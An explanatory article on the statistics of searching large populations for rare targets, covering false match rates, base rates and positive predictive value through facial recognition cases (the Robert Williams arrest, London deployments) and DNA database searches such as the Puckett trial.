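# Searching large populations for rare targets: base rates, top-ranked candidates and the optimizer's curse

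## How a search by score works and how its errors are counted

A search by score looks for rare targets in a large population. A computer calculates a numerical score for every member, and people or machines act on the members that score highest. Police forces look for wanted persons this way, chemists look for molecules that bind to a protein, and some software agents choose their next action by scoring the possible ones. A target is a member that really is what the search is for. The score is a proxy for a fact that nobody has yet checked, such as whether two photographs show the same person.

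Enlarging the population makes it more likely to contain the target. It also adds non-targets that score well by chance, and more of the rare non-targets that score well because of a flaw in the score. Whether the larger search is better depends on how these effects balance, and working that out requires counting errors carefully.

### One search in Michigan

On October 2, 2018, a Shinola store's cameras in Detroit recorded a man stealing five watches. Police later arrested Robert Williams, who had nothing to do with the theft, and his lawsuit against the city made the details of the search public. In *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King*, King (2023) reconstructed the search from depositions and police documents. He is a biometrics researcher, and Williams's lawyers paid him for the work.

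Detroit police sent three still images to the Michigan State Police, where an analyst chose one and cropped it for use as the probe, the image that goes into a search. The probe was poor. A cap and shadows hid part of the face, which King estimated covered about 43 by 44 pixels. Face recognition software reduces a face to a template, a mathematical description of its features. It does the same in advance for every image in the gallery, the stored set of images it searches. Michigan's gallery held about 49 million images, including current and expired driver's license photographs, arrest photographs and some prison photographs.

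The software then compared the probe's template with the stored ones and gave each pair a similarity score. These scores are not probabilities, and each vendor uses its own scale, so no single value means "same person" across vendors. The highest-scoring template on a list may still come from a different person.

Michigan ran two matching programs, one from Rank One Computing and one from NEC, and each returned its 243 highest-scoring images. Rank One's program ranked an expired license photograph of Williams ninth, while NEC's returned no photograph of him. His newer license photograph was in the same gallery, but neither program returned it. The analyst also sent the probe to an FBI system that returns either 50 candidates or none, and it returned none. King could not establish why, but he thinks the poor image is a likely reason.

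The analyst picked Williams from the two lists by eye, without using the scores. A supervisor, who saw only the probe and the one license photograph, approved the choice within four minutes. The report carried a prominent warning that it was an investigative lead and not a positive identification. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), filed for Williams by lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union and a University of Michigan clinic, the report gave neither the score nor the other candidates. The detective's warrant request then described the result as a "hit". The two lists had 486 entries, but the people who acted on the result saw only one name and could not compare it with the others. The city settled the case in June 2024. According to the summary in the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the agreement requires police to have independent and reliable evidence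 before they arrest anyone suggested by a face search.

### A large gallery or a large crowd

Michigan compared one probe with a very large gallery. In live facial recognition, the probes are the faces of a crowd walking past cameras, and the gallery is a short watchlist of people the police want to find. According to the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), cameras at Oxford Circus in London scanned an estimated 50,465 faces on July 23, 2026. The watchlist had 18,100 entries, and the system raised 12 alerts.

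If the software checks every face against every entry on the list of 18,100, that one deployment involved about 913 million comparisons. That is almost nineteen times as many as either Michigan program needed to check its single probe against 49 million photographs. Every comparison of two different people is an opportunity for a false match, so the number of such comparisons matters more than the length of the gallery or the size of the crowd taken alone.

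The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests commercial face recognition software. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* states that, as a working rule, the expected number of false matches grows with the number of searches times the size of the gallery. But a significant minority of search algorithms do not simply run one comparison after another, and some adjust their scores so that a larger gallery does not produce more false matches.

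### Threshold or candidate list

On the afternoon of August 21, 2026, the Metropolitan Police scanned 2,953 faces in Shoreditch, east London, against a watchlist of 18,231. This made about 54 million comparisons, close to the 49 million in the Michigan search. The London system raised no alerts, while each Michigan program returned 243 images.

London and Michigan used different software and pictures, and they also had different rules for what counts as a result. London's system reports a match only when a pair's score reaches a threshold (0.64 on that system's scale). Michigan used a candidate list of the *k* highest-scoring members of the gallery, with *k* set at 243. King concludes that the agency had either switched the threshold off or set it so low that the list would always fill up.

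A search with a threshold can return no candidates, which is the correct result when the target is absent. A search that returns a candidate list always produces names as long as the software can process the image, so being on the list means only that the rest of the gallery scored lower. Nobody knew whether the thief's photograph was in Michigan's gallery. If it wasn't, every name on both lists was wrong. Even if it was there and a program found it, up to 242 of the 243 entries on that program's list were still wrong.

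Lists are still useful because they can preserve correct matches that have weak scores. In NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), for at least 5% of images, the software put the right person first but with a score too weak to separate true matches from false ones. A strict threshold discards those matches, while an examiner with a list has some chance of recovering them. NIST therefore distinguishes investigation, where the threshold is zero and a person always reviews the candidates, from identification, where the threshold is high and a person steps in only occasionally. Problems arise when someone receives the result of an investigation and treats it as an identification.

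### The rates and what each one counts

The false match rate (FMR) is the chance that a single comparison between images of two different people scores above the threshold. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the chance that an entire search whose target is not in the gallery reports at least one match.

The FMR and FPIR can differ by many orders of magnitude for the same software at the same setting. NIST ran 331,254 searches for people who were absent from a gallery of 26.1 million photographs, or about 8.6 trillion comparisons. At a threshold where one search in 400 produced a false match (the FPIR), there were about 828 false matches. Dividing 828 by 8.6 trillion gives an FMR of roughly one in ten billion. A seller could quote "one in ten billion" and a critic "one in 400" for the same test. If the software always returns a candidate list of fixed length, the FPIR is 100%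 however good the algorithm is, because a search for anyone outside the gallery still returns names.

The miss rate is the share of searches that fail to return a target who is in the gallery. It too depends on the output rule. In a gallery of 12 million people, the two best algorithms in NIST's test left the right person out of the top 50 in fewer than 0.1% of searches. Under a threshold strict enough to hold the FPIR to one in a thousand, the best algorithm missed 7.9%. (These are results for software of 2018, and they matter here for the gap between them.)

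None of these rates takes account of the base rate, which is the share of targets in the whole population searched. At Oxford Circus, it was the share of passers-by who were on the watchlist. In Michigan, it was at most a few photographs of one man among 49 million. The positive predictive value (PPV), also called precision, is the share of reported matches that are real targets. A detective who receives a match needs the PPV, but a laboratory cannot calculate it without knowing the base rate in the population that the detective searched.

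### What "99.9% accurate" leaves out

Accuracy claims for face recognition usually refer to the miss rate. King mentions figures as high as 99.99% for the best algorithms under ideal conditions, with a gallery of 12 million mugshots. The 2019 edition of the NIST test, which he cites, supports slightly less, since its lowest miss rate is 0.038%, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 99.96%. Both figures cover only searches whose target is in the gallery, so they don't measure what happens when the target is missing.

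Suppose, more generously, that a system flags 99.9% of the targets and passes over 99.9% of everyone else. The counts below are invented and assume a population of one million people.

| Targets among 1,000,000 people | Real targets flagged | Others flagged | Share of matches that are real (PPV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 99,900 | 900 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 999 | 999 | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |

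The system is equally accurate in every row. Only the base rate changes, and as it falls, the PPV drops from 99% to 1% (Bayes' rule gives the general formula). With ten targets, a device that never flagged anyone would find none of them, yet it would classify 99.999% of the population correctly, a higher accuracy than the real system's.

Official statistics raise a similar difficulty, because an error rate depends on what the errors are divided by. At Cricklewood Broadway on August 3, 2026, the Metropolitan Police scanned about 3,500 faces and received six alerts, one of which officers confirmed as false. The force divides by faces and so records a false alert rate of 0.028%, whereas dividing by alerts gives one in six. The force also divided by faces, more than three million of them, to get the 0.0003% rate it announced for an earlier period, as reported in the BBC's *'No arrests from false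 facial recognition alerts'*.

Dividing false alerts by the number of faces scanned is legitimate. Nearly everyone who walks past is not on the watchlist, so the result is close to an FPIR and estimates how likely a passer-by is to be wrongly stopped. It does not measure how far an officer can trust an alert. London's alerts have often been reliable by that measure. At Oxford Circus, officers confirmed 11 of the 12 alerts as true and left one unconfirmed. A search for rare targets can still return mostly true matches if the threshold keeps the false match rate low enough.

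Sussex Police called its system "100 percent" accurate because all 61 alerts it produced from 180,000 faces were correct, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. That is a PPV of 100%, but on a small sample. If 4% of alerts were false in the long run, 61 alerts would still all be correct about one time in twelve. The PPV also doesn't count wanted people who walked past the camera without triggering an alert.

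### Three separate questions

The number of reported matches that are false depends on all the rates above. Someone who has to choose from a ranked list will also want to know how much the top score overstates that candidate's true value, and whether the candidates at the very top are worse than the ones just below them.

In a hypothetical computer search for a drug, three molecules score 100, 95 and 90. Laboratory work later shows that their true values on the same scale are 70, 65 and 60. The scores were far too high, as the highest scores in a large search tend to be (the optimizer's curse), but the chemist who picked the top molecule still picked the best one. In a second case, the scores are the same but the true values are 5, 65 and 60. The top molecule here is an artifact, a rare non-target that scores very high because of a flaw in the score rather than ordinary random error. Subtracting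 30 points from every score would have made the chemist's expectations more realistic in the first case, but it would leave the artifact ranked first in the second.

The answers can also differ when a list consists almost entirely of false matches but has its one real target at the top. Such a list is good enough for an examiner with time to check it. We cannot tell from the Michigan search whether the top ranks were worse than the lower ones, because the analyst reported no detailed comparison for any of the other 485 images.

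The kinds of evidence on these questions have different limits. Theory shows what follows from stated assumptions, such as that every comparison carries the same small risk of error. It cannot show whether a given product meets those assumptions, and the algorithms that are exceptions to NIST's rule about gallery size do not meet them.

In a controlled test, the tester knows the right answer to every search, so they can count misses as well as false matches. They can also vary the gallery size while keeping everything else fixed. The main weakness of these tests is that their conditions can differ from those of real searches. NIST mostly used mugshots of cooperative subjects and did not measure how well human examiners judge the candidates. The Detroit probe image had an estimated 17 to 20 pixels between the eyes, and King knew of no large-scale evaluation with images that coarse.

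Records of systems in use reflect real crowds, cameras and base rates, but they cover only what the system flagged. The Metropolitan Police's table has no column for misses, so the empty result in Shoreditch may mean that nobody on the watchlist came by, or that the system missed somebody who did.

Individual cases show in detail how a score leads to an arrest, including the steps at which people dropped the warnings and the rival candidates. These cases become public because something went wrong, often through one side's lawyers, and they don't show how many similar searches ended well.

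## Why false matches grow with the number searched and swamp rare targets

A system that wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons is very good at comparing two photographs, but it produces a false match in most searches of a gallery of a million strangers. In *Biometric Decision Landscapes* (2000), Daugman, a Cambridge researcher who develops iris recognition algorithms, derived how the chance of a false match grows with gallery size for biometric searches in general.

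Suppose that the person sought isn't in the gallery, so any match is false. Each comparison has a probability of 1 − FMR of producing no match. If the comparisons are independent, the probability that all N of them produce none is (1 − FMR)^N. The FPIR is whatever remains:

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

When N × FMR is far below 1, the FPIR is almost exactly N × FMR. At an FMR of one in a million, the formula gives these values:

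| Gallery size (N) | Expected false matches per search (N × FMR) | FPIR |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

As the gallery grows, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) levels off because a probability cannot exceed 100%, but the number of false matches keeps rising. To hold the FPIR at 0.1% in a gallery of 10 million, the system would need a false match rate of one in 10 billion.

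Daugman concludes that a system for searching N records must be roughly N times better than one that checks a person against a single record. In his example, a system that wrongly accepts one stranger in 1,000 produces a false match in 18% of searches through 200 records and 86% of searches through 2,000.

The number of false matches grows even faster when an agency compares everyone in a database with everyone else, for instance to find people who have registered twice, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of people. *Searching for doppelgängers* calls this the "biometric birthday problem", after the puzzle in which 23 people are enough to make a shared birthday more likely than not. At an FMR of one in a million, about 1,200 people are enough to make at least one false match more likely than not.

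### What one alert is worth

The number of true alerts is the number of targets times the share of them that the system flags. The number of false alerts is the number of non-targets times the share of those that it flags. Dividing the first product by the second gives Bayes' rule in its odds form:

odds that an alert is true = (targets ÷ non-targets) × (share of targets flagged ÷ share of non-targets flagged)

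The first bracket is the base rate, written as odds. The second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much an alert should raise confidence. Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, recommends this form because it reduces the calculation to one multiplication. The PPV is the resulting odds divided by one plus those odds.

Suppose a system screens a million people, of whom 100 are targets, and flags 90% of the targets and 0.1% of everyone else. It raises 90 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so the PPV is about 8%. In odds, the base rate is 1 to 9,999, and multiplying it by the likelihood ratio of 900 gives odds of about 1 to 11 that an alert is true. If the targets are ten times rarer, the system raises 9 true alerts and still about 1,000 false ones, and the PPV falls to 0.9%.

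Searching more people lowers the PPV when the added group has a smaller share of targets. If a second million people also includes 100 targets, true and false alerts both double and the PPV stays at 8%. If the second million includes only ten, the whole search yields 99 true alerts and about 2,000 false ones, and the PPV drops below 5%. The extreme case is a search for one particular person, because once that person's photographs are in the gallery, further records can add only false matches.

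When cameras scan a crowd, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of non-targets flagged, and it grows with the watchlist. Doubling the watchlist roughly doubles the FPIR, so the positive predictive value (PPV) falls unless the new entries also double the number of targets in the crowd.

### Raising the threshold or testing again

An operator can reduce false alerts by raising the threshold or following each alert with a second test. The table shows both remedies for the million people with 100 targets. All the counts are invented.

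| Method | True alerts | False alerts | Targets missed | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 90 | 1,000 | 10 | 8% |
| Higher threshold | 70 | 100 | 30 | 41% |
| Original threshold, then an independent second test | 81 | 10 | 19 | 89% |
| Original threshold, then a second test that shares the first one's errors | 81 | 500 | 19 | 14% |

The higher threshold removes nine-tenths of the false alerts but triples the number of missed targets. The value of this trade depends on how quickly non-target scores thin out as the threshold rises. For iris codes, they thin out very fast. Daugman's system measures the fraction of bits that differ between two codes, so a lower threshold is stricter. In *Why False Match Probability does not Accumulate in Large Database Searches*, he reports that lowering it from 0.33 to 0.29 cuts the FMR from one in 4 million to one in 13 billion. He credits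 this rapid drop with allowing a system in the United Arab Emirates to make, by his account, 3 billion comparisons a day without false matches. The title is consistent with his formula because the system tightens its threshold as the database grows. He adds that biometrics without the same mathematical structure lack this advantage. He lists no miss rates, so his figures don't show how many more targets a stricter threshold misses.

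In the third row, the second test confirms 90% of the targets that reach it and 1% of the non-targets, so its likelihood ratio is 90. Multiplying the earlier odds of 1 to 11 by 90 gives odds of about 8 to 1 that an alert that passes both tests is a target.

When targets are rare, adding a weak test to a strong one can remove far more errors than it adds, as long as the two tests' errors are independent. Daugman warns that adding the weak test can make matters worse, but his result depends on having as many genuine users as impostors. He combines a test that errs once in 1,000 times, in either direction, with one that errs once in 100, and accepts only people who pass both. Over 100,000 genuine users and 100,000 impostors, the combination makes 1,100 errors and the stronger test alone makes 200, because the weaker test rejects so many genuine users. If the same two tests screen a million people,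 100 of whom are targets, the second test cuts false alerts from about 1,000 to 10, while expected missed targets rise from 0.1 to 1.1.

The last row of the table drops that condition. The second test still errs on only 1% of people in general, but it wrongly confirms half of those the first test wrongly flagged, perhaps because they look like the target. Its likelihood ratio is then 1.8, so the PPV rises only from 8% to 14%. Predicting what a second test will add therefore requires its error rate among people the first test wrongly flagged.

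An experiment in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) comes close to measuring this. In it, 104 students studied photographs of a man until they could sort them from photographs of other people, then looked for him in lineups of six photographs. In most lineups, the researchers replaced him with the stranger whom a face recognition program had ranked as most similar to him in a gallery. Students picked this stranger in about 8% of lineups when the gallery held 500 or 5,000 images, and in 20% when it held about 24,000.

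In lineups that did include the right man, the students picked him a little over half the time. Dividing that share by the error rates gives the likelihood ratio of a witness's choice, which is between six and seven after a search of the smallest gallery and below three after a search of the largest. A witness is therefore a weaker check on the software when it has searched more faces. The exact ratios deserve little weight because the experiment used only eight men as suspects, the students had studied photographs rather than witnessed a crime, and the largest gallery came from a later version of the image collection. Argueta and colleagues also claim that larger galleries make witnesses more confident in their mistakes, but the evidence is thin. Confidence was higher with the largest gallery than with the middle one, but not significantly higher than with the smallest.

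Under an Indiana law that took effect in 2026, police may not hold a lineup for a suspect they found by face recognition unless they have other evidence against that person. The arithmetic of false matches is a reason to require such evidence.

### Lookalikes, relatives and the make-up of the gallery

The growth formula assumes that a search is a series of separate comparisons, that these comparisons are independent, and that everyone has the same FMR. Some algorithms don't search by making separate comparisons. Real galleries also contain brothers, cousins and unrelated lookalikes, and a person with a close lookalike in the gallery has a much higher risk of a false match than the average FMR suggests.

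Suppose the average FMR is one in a million, but one person in ten has an FMR of one in 100,000 and everyone else never produces a false match. In a gallery of a million, the FPIR formula predicts a false match in 63% of searches. The real figure is 10%, because searches for people in the high-risk tenth produce about ten false matches each and the other searches produce none. The average is one false match per search in both cases. N × FMR therefore remains a sound estimate of the total number of false matches when risk is uneven, but the FPIR formula can be badly wrong, and neither number shows who bears the risk.

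NIST uses a matrix to account for differences between demographic groups. Each entry, FMR_ij, is the rate at which images of people in group *i* falsely match images of people in group *j*. If the gallery holds n_j people from group *j*, the FPIR for a search with a probe from group *i* is approximately:

FPIR_i ≈ FMR_i1 × n_1 + FMR_i2 × n_2 + … (one term for each group)

An invented gallery holds 800,000 people from group A and 200,000 from group B. The software makes false matches only within a group, at a rate of one in 100 million comparisons. Although it is equally accurate for both groups, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is 0.8% for people in group A and 0.2% for people in group B. If the software confuses members of group B with one another five times as often, their FPIR rises to 1%, which is higher than group A's. The number of false matches in each group also depends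 on how often police search for its members.

NIST notes that many researchers consider the false match rates of fingerprints and irises to be the same across all groups. Face recognition is more like the invented example. Argueta and colleagues point out that doubling the number of men in a gallery lowers accuracy for men but makes no noticeable difference for women. However, NIST found significant rates of false matches between young males and females.

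For the same reason, dividing a gallery into sections may help less than expected. If software confuses men only with other men, limiting a search to men skips only comparisons that carried no risk of a false match. Daugman makes this argument about fingerprints, which examiners can sort into whorls, loops and arches. Even in the best case, three sections can cut comparisons only to about a third, and a large search may need to cut them by a factor of many thousands. Sorting also adds errors, and Daugman cites tests of four fingerprint systems that put 1% to 5% of prints in the wrong section, where a later search will miss them.

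### From psychological tests to computer security

Psychologists encountered the base-rate problem decades before face recognition was in use. In *Detection of Suicidal Patients* (1954), Rosen used suicide to show how hard it is to predict any infrequent event. Meehl and Rosen then applied the reasoning to psychological tests in general in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (1955). They held that a test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. They complained that published studies almost never reported base rates, so readers could not tell whether most tests met this standard.

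*Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* also describes colleagues who confused the chance that a person with a given diagnosis shows a certain sign with the chance that a person who shows the sign has the diagnosis. In the million-person example, the corresponding figures are 90% and 8%.

That example fails Meehl and Rosen's standard, because the system makes about 1,010 wrong decisions, while a device that flagged no one would make only 100.

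Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), applied the argument to software that watches computer networks for attacks. He imagined a small network that logs a million records a day. Each event takes up ten records, so there are 100,000 events a day, and two of them are attacks. A detector that catches every attack and raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 100,000 has a PPV of 66%. If it catches only 70% of attacks, the PPV is still 58%. But if it raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 1,000, it produces 100 false alarms a day, and the PPV is about 2% even if it catches every attack.

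Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits such detectors more than their ability to recognize attacks does. He compared his requirement with published tests and found that several detectors had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, though a few came close to the requirement. The tests date from the 1990s, and he acknowledged that he had assumed the number of attacks per day, but his reasoning holds whenever attacks are rare. Erbacher and colleagues (2022) revisited his argument in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* and urged researchers to study false positives as closely as true positives.

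### When a low PPV is acceptable

Meehl and Rosen's standard, as applied above, gives a false alert the same weight as a missed target. But a search can be worthwhile even when most of its alerts are wrong, if checking an alert costs little and finding a target is valuable. An alert is worth following up when the PPV times the value of finding a target exceeds the cost of the follow-up.

At a PPV of 8%, someone has to check about 12 alerts for each target found. If each check costs $5, all 1,090 alerts cost $5,450, or about $61 per target found, which is worthwhile if finding a target is worth thousands of dollars. If police instead arrest everyone the system flags, and each wrongful arrest does $10,000 worth of harm, the 1,000 false alerts do $10 million worth of harm, or about $111,000 per target found, even though the PPV is the same. The calculation has to include the harm to people whom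 the system wrongly flags, which the organization running the search may not bear itself.

An average cost per target can also mislead someone who is choosing a threshold. In the earlier table, lowering the threshold to its original level finds 20 more targets and adds 900 false alerts. The PPV of these additional alerts is only about 2%, and at $5 a check each additional target costs $230, nearly four times the average. Likewise, the decision to enlarge a search should rest on the PPV among the people who would be added, which may be far below the PPV of the search so far.

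Low precision can also make the checks less reliable. Axelsson expected that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would soon ignore all alarms, even if there were few enough to investigate each one. He knew of no experiments on this in intrusion detection and relied on studies of people who monitor equipment in places such as power stations, mills and large ships. The problem should be smaller when a laboratory instrument checks the candidates, as in a search for drugs, because the instrument's accuracy doesn't depend on how many earlier candidates failed.

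## What a single match in a DNA database is worth

The growth formula predicts how often a search will produce a false match, but a jury considers the evidence after a search has already matched one person. Statisticians have disagreed since the 1990s about whether the size of the database weakens the evidence against that person. The trial of John Puckett shows how much the answer can matter.

In 1972 someone sexually assaulted and killed Diana Sylvester, a nurse in San Francisco. Felch and Dolan (2008), in *DNA matches aren't always a lock*, report that a 2004 search of California's offender database linked badly deteriorated sperm from the crime to Puckett, who was by then about 70 and used a wheelchair. A forensic DNA profile records the lengths of DNA fragments at several places on the genome, called loci or markers. Laboratories at the time normally used 13 markers, but according to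 Prison Legal News' *Cold Case Hits Use Vastly Exaggerated DNA “Match” Statistics*, only five and a half were usable in this sample. An analyst inferred another two and a half from signals too faint to be conclusive, which brought the total to the minimum needed to search the profiles of 338,000 people.

No other physical evidence tied Puckett to the crime. The jury heard that a random person's DNA had a one in 1.1 million chance of matching, and convicted him (Type Investigations, *DNA's Dirty Little Secret*, 2010).

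The figure of one in 1.1 million is the random match probability, the chance that an unrelated person picked at random has the same profile as the crime sample. It corresponds to the false match rate in face recognition. Multiplying it by the 338,000 profiles in the database gives 0.31, the number of matches to expect by chance if the killer was not in the database. The dispute is over whether the jury should have heard "one in 1.1 million" or "about one in three".

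### The National Research Council's rule

A committee of the US National Research Council recommended the multiplication in 1996. The National Academies' *Statistical Issues*, a chapter of the committee's report, compares a database search to tossing coins. If someone tosses 20 fair coins once, the chance that all land heads is about one in a million, so seeing that result would be a reason to suspect the coins. With enough repeats, 20 heads will eventually turn up even if the coins are fair.

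The committee tests the hypothesis that whoever left the sample is not in the database. If so, any match is a coincidence, and the probability of finding one is at most the random match probability times the number of people searched. When this product is very small, coincidence is a poor explanation. In Puckett's case the product is almost one in three (the exact formula gives 26%), so coincidence is hard to rule out.

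In 1992 an earlier committee had recommended a stricter approach, in which laboratories would use a database match only as grounds for testing further markers and give the jury the statistics for those markers alone. The 1996 committee objected that a small sample might not have enough markers left to test after the search, and the Sylvester sample did not have enough even for the search itself.

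The 1996 committee also noted that its rule needs changing when a database covers much of the population. It wrote that a search of the whole population should give a definitive answer.

### The case for a slightly stronger match

*Evaluating DNA Profile Evidence When the Suspect Is Identified Through a Database* (Balding and Donnelly, 1996) uses that exception to argue against the rule. Suppose a database holds everyone on earth and exactly one profile matches. Laboratory errors aside, that person left the sample. But the search was certain to find a match, so an argument based on the chance of finding one would imply that the match is worthless as evidence.

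On one view, the evidence consists of two facts: this person matches, and the other people in the database do not. Because the second fact rules out other possible suspects, a sole match after a search is slightly stronger evidence than a match with someone the police already suspected and tested alone.

Balding and Donnelly also imagine two trials. In one, a shaky eyewitness leads the police to a man whose DNA then matches. In the other, a database search finds the man and the same eyewitness identifies him afterwards. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, both juries have the same information and no reason to weigh it differently. They add that, under the multiplication rule, a defense lawyer could demand a search of every available database after a client had matched, and then argue that finding no one else had weakened the case.

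Donnelly and Friedman (1999), in *DNA Database Searches and the Legal Consumption of Scientific Evidence*, put a size on the effect. Let R be one divided by the random match probability, D the number of people in the database who did not match, and U the number of people outside it who could have left the sample. If all of them were equally likely sources beforehand, then:

likelihood ratio of a sole match = R × (1 + D ÷ U)

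When the database is a small part of the population, D ÷ U is close to zero and the search hardly changes the strength of the match. When everyone has been tested, the ratio becomes infinite.

A DNA match with a high likelihood ratio can still leave a weak case. When police test a man they already suspect, other evidence has raised the odds that he is the source before the DNA result, but a man found through a database search starts as one of perhaps millions of possible sources.

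### One case worked both ways

Suppose a sample is equally likely to have come from any of 2.1 million people, 100,000 of whom are in the database. The random match probability is one in a million, and the search returns exactly one man.

| | Is the source someone in the database? | Is this man the source? |
|---|---|---|
| Odds before the search | 1 to 20 | 1 to 2.1 million |
| Likelihood ratio of the sole match | 10 | 1.05 million |
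| Odds after the search | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |

The left column follows the National Research Council, which divides R by the size of the database. The right column follows Donnelly and Friedman. Both give odds of 1 to 2, a probability of one in three. About two of the 2 million untested people should share the profile by chance, so the man in the database is one of about three candidates, which gives the same probability.

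The columns must agree, because once only one person in the database matches, he is the source if anyone in it is. Donnelly and Friedman accept the council's calculation but call it "the right answer to the wrong question". They object on practical grounds, because an expert witness gives the jury only the middle row and jurors supply the starting odds themselves. Jurors who apply the ratio of 10 to this man instead of the whole database will put the odds that he is the source at 1 to 210,000, which is far too low.

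The adjusted figure can mislead in the other direction too. Under the council's rule, the jury would hear "one in ten". A juror who took that for the chance that the man is innocent would be 90% sure that the man left the sample, when the right figure is 33%. The committee warns against this error, known as the prosecutor's fallacy. The error is much worse with the unadjusted "one in a million".

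Enlarging the database separates the two questions further. The population and the match probability below are the same as before.

| People in database | People untested | Chance of at least one match if the source is not in the database | Chance that a sole match is the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2,000,000 | 10% | 33% |
| 1,100,000 | 1,000,000 | 67% | 50% |
| 2,000,000 | 100,000 | 86% | 91% |

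A bigger database is more likely to produce a false match, but if it produces only one match, that match is more likely to be right. In the second row, the council's likelihood ratio falls below one, so the match counts as slight evidence that the source is not in the database. Yet the same match raises the probability that the man who matched is the source from one in 2.1 million to one half. The last column applies only when the search returns one person. Large databases will more often return several people, and if two match, neither can have more than an even chance of being the source without other evidence.

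All these results assume that everyone was equally likely to be the culprit before the search. Donnelly and Friedman's full formula drops this assumption, since people in an offender database may be more likely to be the culprit than people outside it. If each person in the database was ten times as likely, the odds in the first row rise tenfold, from 1:2 to 5:1. By comparison, excluding everyone else in the database strengthened the match by only 5% in the original example, by Donnelly and Friedman's measure.

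If, before the match was considered, 2 million untested men were each as likely as Puckett to be the source of the DNA, the probability that it was his would be about 35%. The prosecution could also cite his history of rape and his presence in the Bay Area. Those facts raise the odds, but a DNA expert cannot say by how much. The 35% figure also depends on the eight markers having been read correctly, although the analyst had inferred some of them.

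### What to tell a jury

Donnelly and Friedman would give jurors the unadjusted match probability and leave the defense lawyer to point out that little else implicates the client. They accept that a match may influence police and witnesses afterwards, but treat this as a weakness in the later evidence. Kaye's *Rounding Up the Usual Suspects* (2008) also argues for admitting the unadjusted figure, but criticizes courts that reached the same result by avoiding the statistical debate.

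*The Evidential Value in the DNA Database Search Controversy* (2003) points out that both sides of the dispute used likelihood ratios to measure the evidence. Balding and Donnelly concluded that a search slightly strengthens a match, and the statistician Anders Stockmarr concluded the opposite. *A Bayesian network approach to the database search problem in criminal proceedings* calculates separately how likely the source is to be the suspect, someone else in the database or someone outside it, instead of choosing one pair of hypotheses at the start.

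Donnelly and Friedman have the better argument about what a trial must decide, but their remedy relies on a lawyer to explain low starting odds to jurors who have just heard "one in a million". An expert could reduce the risk that jurors overlook those odds by also telling them how many untested people would probably match, which was two in the worked example. That number is most useful when the DNA match is nearly the whole case. When other evidence already points to the suspect, the number can make the case look weaker than it is, because similar evidence is unlikely to exist against the others who share the profile.

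### The matching pairs in Arizona

In 2001 Kathryn Troyer, an analyst in Arizona, reported that two unrelated men in the state's database, one white and one black, matched at nine of 13 loci. *Empirical testing of DNA match probabilities* gives the random match probability for those nine loci as one in 754 million among Caucasians and one in 561 billion among African Americans.

According to the Los Angeles Times (2008), a California defense lawyer named Barlow subpoenaed a search of the whole Arizona database and later cited such matches in the Sylvester case. DNA-View's *Arizona DNA Database Matches* lists the results for the database's 65,493 profiles: 122 pairs matched at 9 loci, 20 at 10, 1 at 11 and 1 at 12.

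These counts are compatible with the tiny probabilities that experts quote in court because they come from a different kind of search. As in the birthday problem, the search compares everyone with everyone else, here about 2.1 billion pairs. Each pair could also match at any nine of the 13 loci, and there are 715 ways to choose nine.

An essay quoted in Schneier on Security's *DNA Matching and the Birthday Paradox* (2008) assumes that two people have a 7.5% chance of matching at any one locus. Their chance of matching at nine particular loci is then one in 13 billion. But there are 715 ways to choose nine loci from 13, so the chance that a pair matches at any nine and differs at the other four is about one in 25 million. Among 2.1 billion pairs, the expected number of nine-locus matches is therefore 84. It rises to 147 if the chance of a match at each locus is 8%, so the 122 matches observed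 are unremarkable.

The same model predicts only about three pairs that match at ten loci, but Arizona's database had 20. The model wrongly treats everyone as unrelated and all loci as equally variable. The pairs that matched at 11 and 12 loci were siblings. According to teaching slides from the University of Washington, the statistician James Curran concluded in 2010 that fuller genetic theory predicts the Arizona matches.

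A search for one crime sample makes only one comparison per person in the database. If a sample had the one in 754 million profile and came from someone outside the Arizona database, a search would produce a chance match about once in 11,500 tries. The two men also differed at other loci, so a complete crime sample from one would have excluded the other. But a degraded sample could have implicated the wrong man, because if only those nine loci had been readable, each man would have matched the other's DNA.

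### Thresholds for growing databases

The National Research Council's product is the right number for a database manager deciding which matches to report. The Daily Journal's *Guilt by the Numbers* reports that California's automated search produced up to 50 potential matches a week, of which analysts judged about nine definitive.

INTERPOL requires at least six matching loci before it reports a hit between countries, however large the database. Since 2016, the US national database has accepted profiles with as few as eight loci if their random match probability is no higher than one in ten million. The probability given in Puckett's trial was too high to qualify. A profile that just meets this limit would still match two people by chance, on average, in a database of 20 million.

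Laurent, Burgers and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Fast-Fourier-Transform-Based Dynamic Likelihood Ratio Framework for Controlling False Positives* that such fixed rules fail as databases grow. In their method, the administrator chooses how many false matches are tolerable, and software calculates the likelihood ratio a match must reach, given the loci compared and the number of comparisons. The method can also accept matches at only a few loci if the shared variants are rare. They tested it on simulated profiles. Some of them work for INTERPOL, but their proposal is research and not official policy.

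### Why the argument does not carry over to faces

A DNA search can strengthen the evidence against a sole match because a clear difference at one locus virtually rules a person out. A low face recognition score does not rule a person out in the same way. The Michigan program that listed Robert Williams's old license photograph left out his newer one, though both showed the same man. Williams was also not the only person the program listed.

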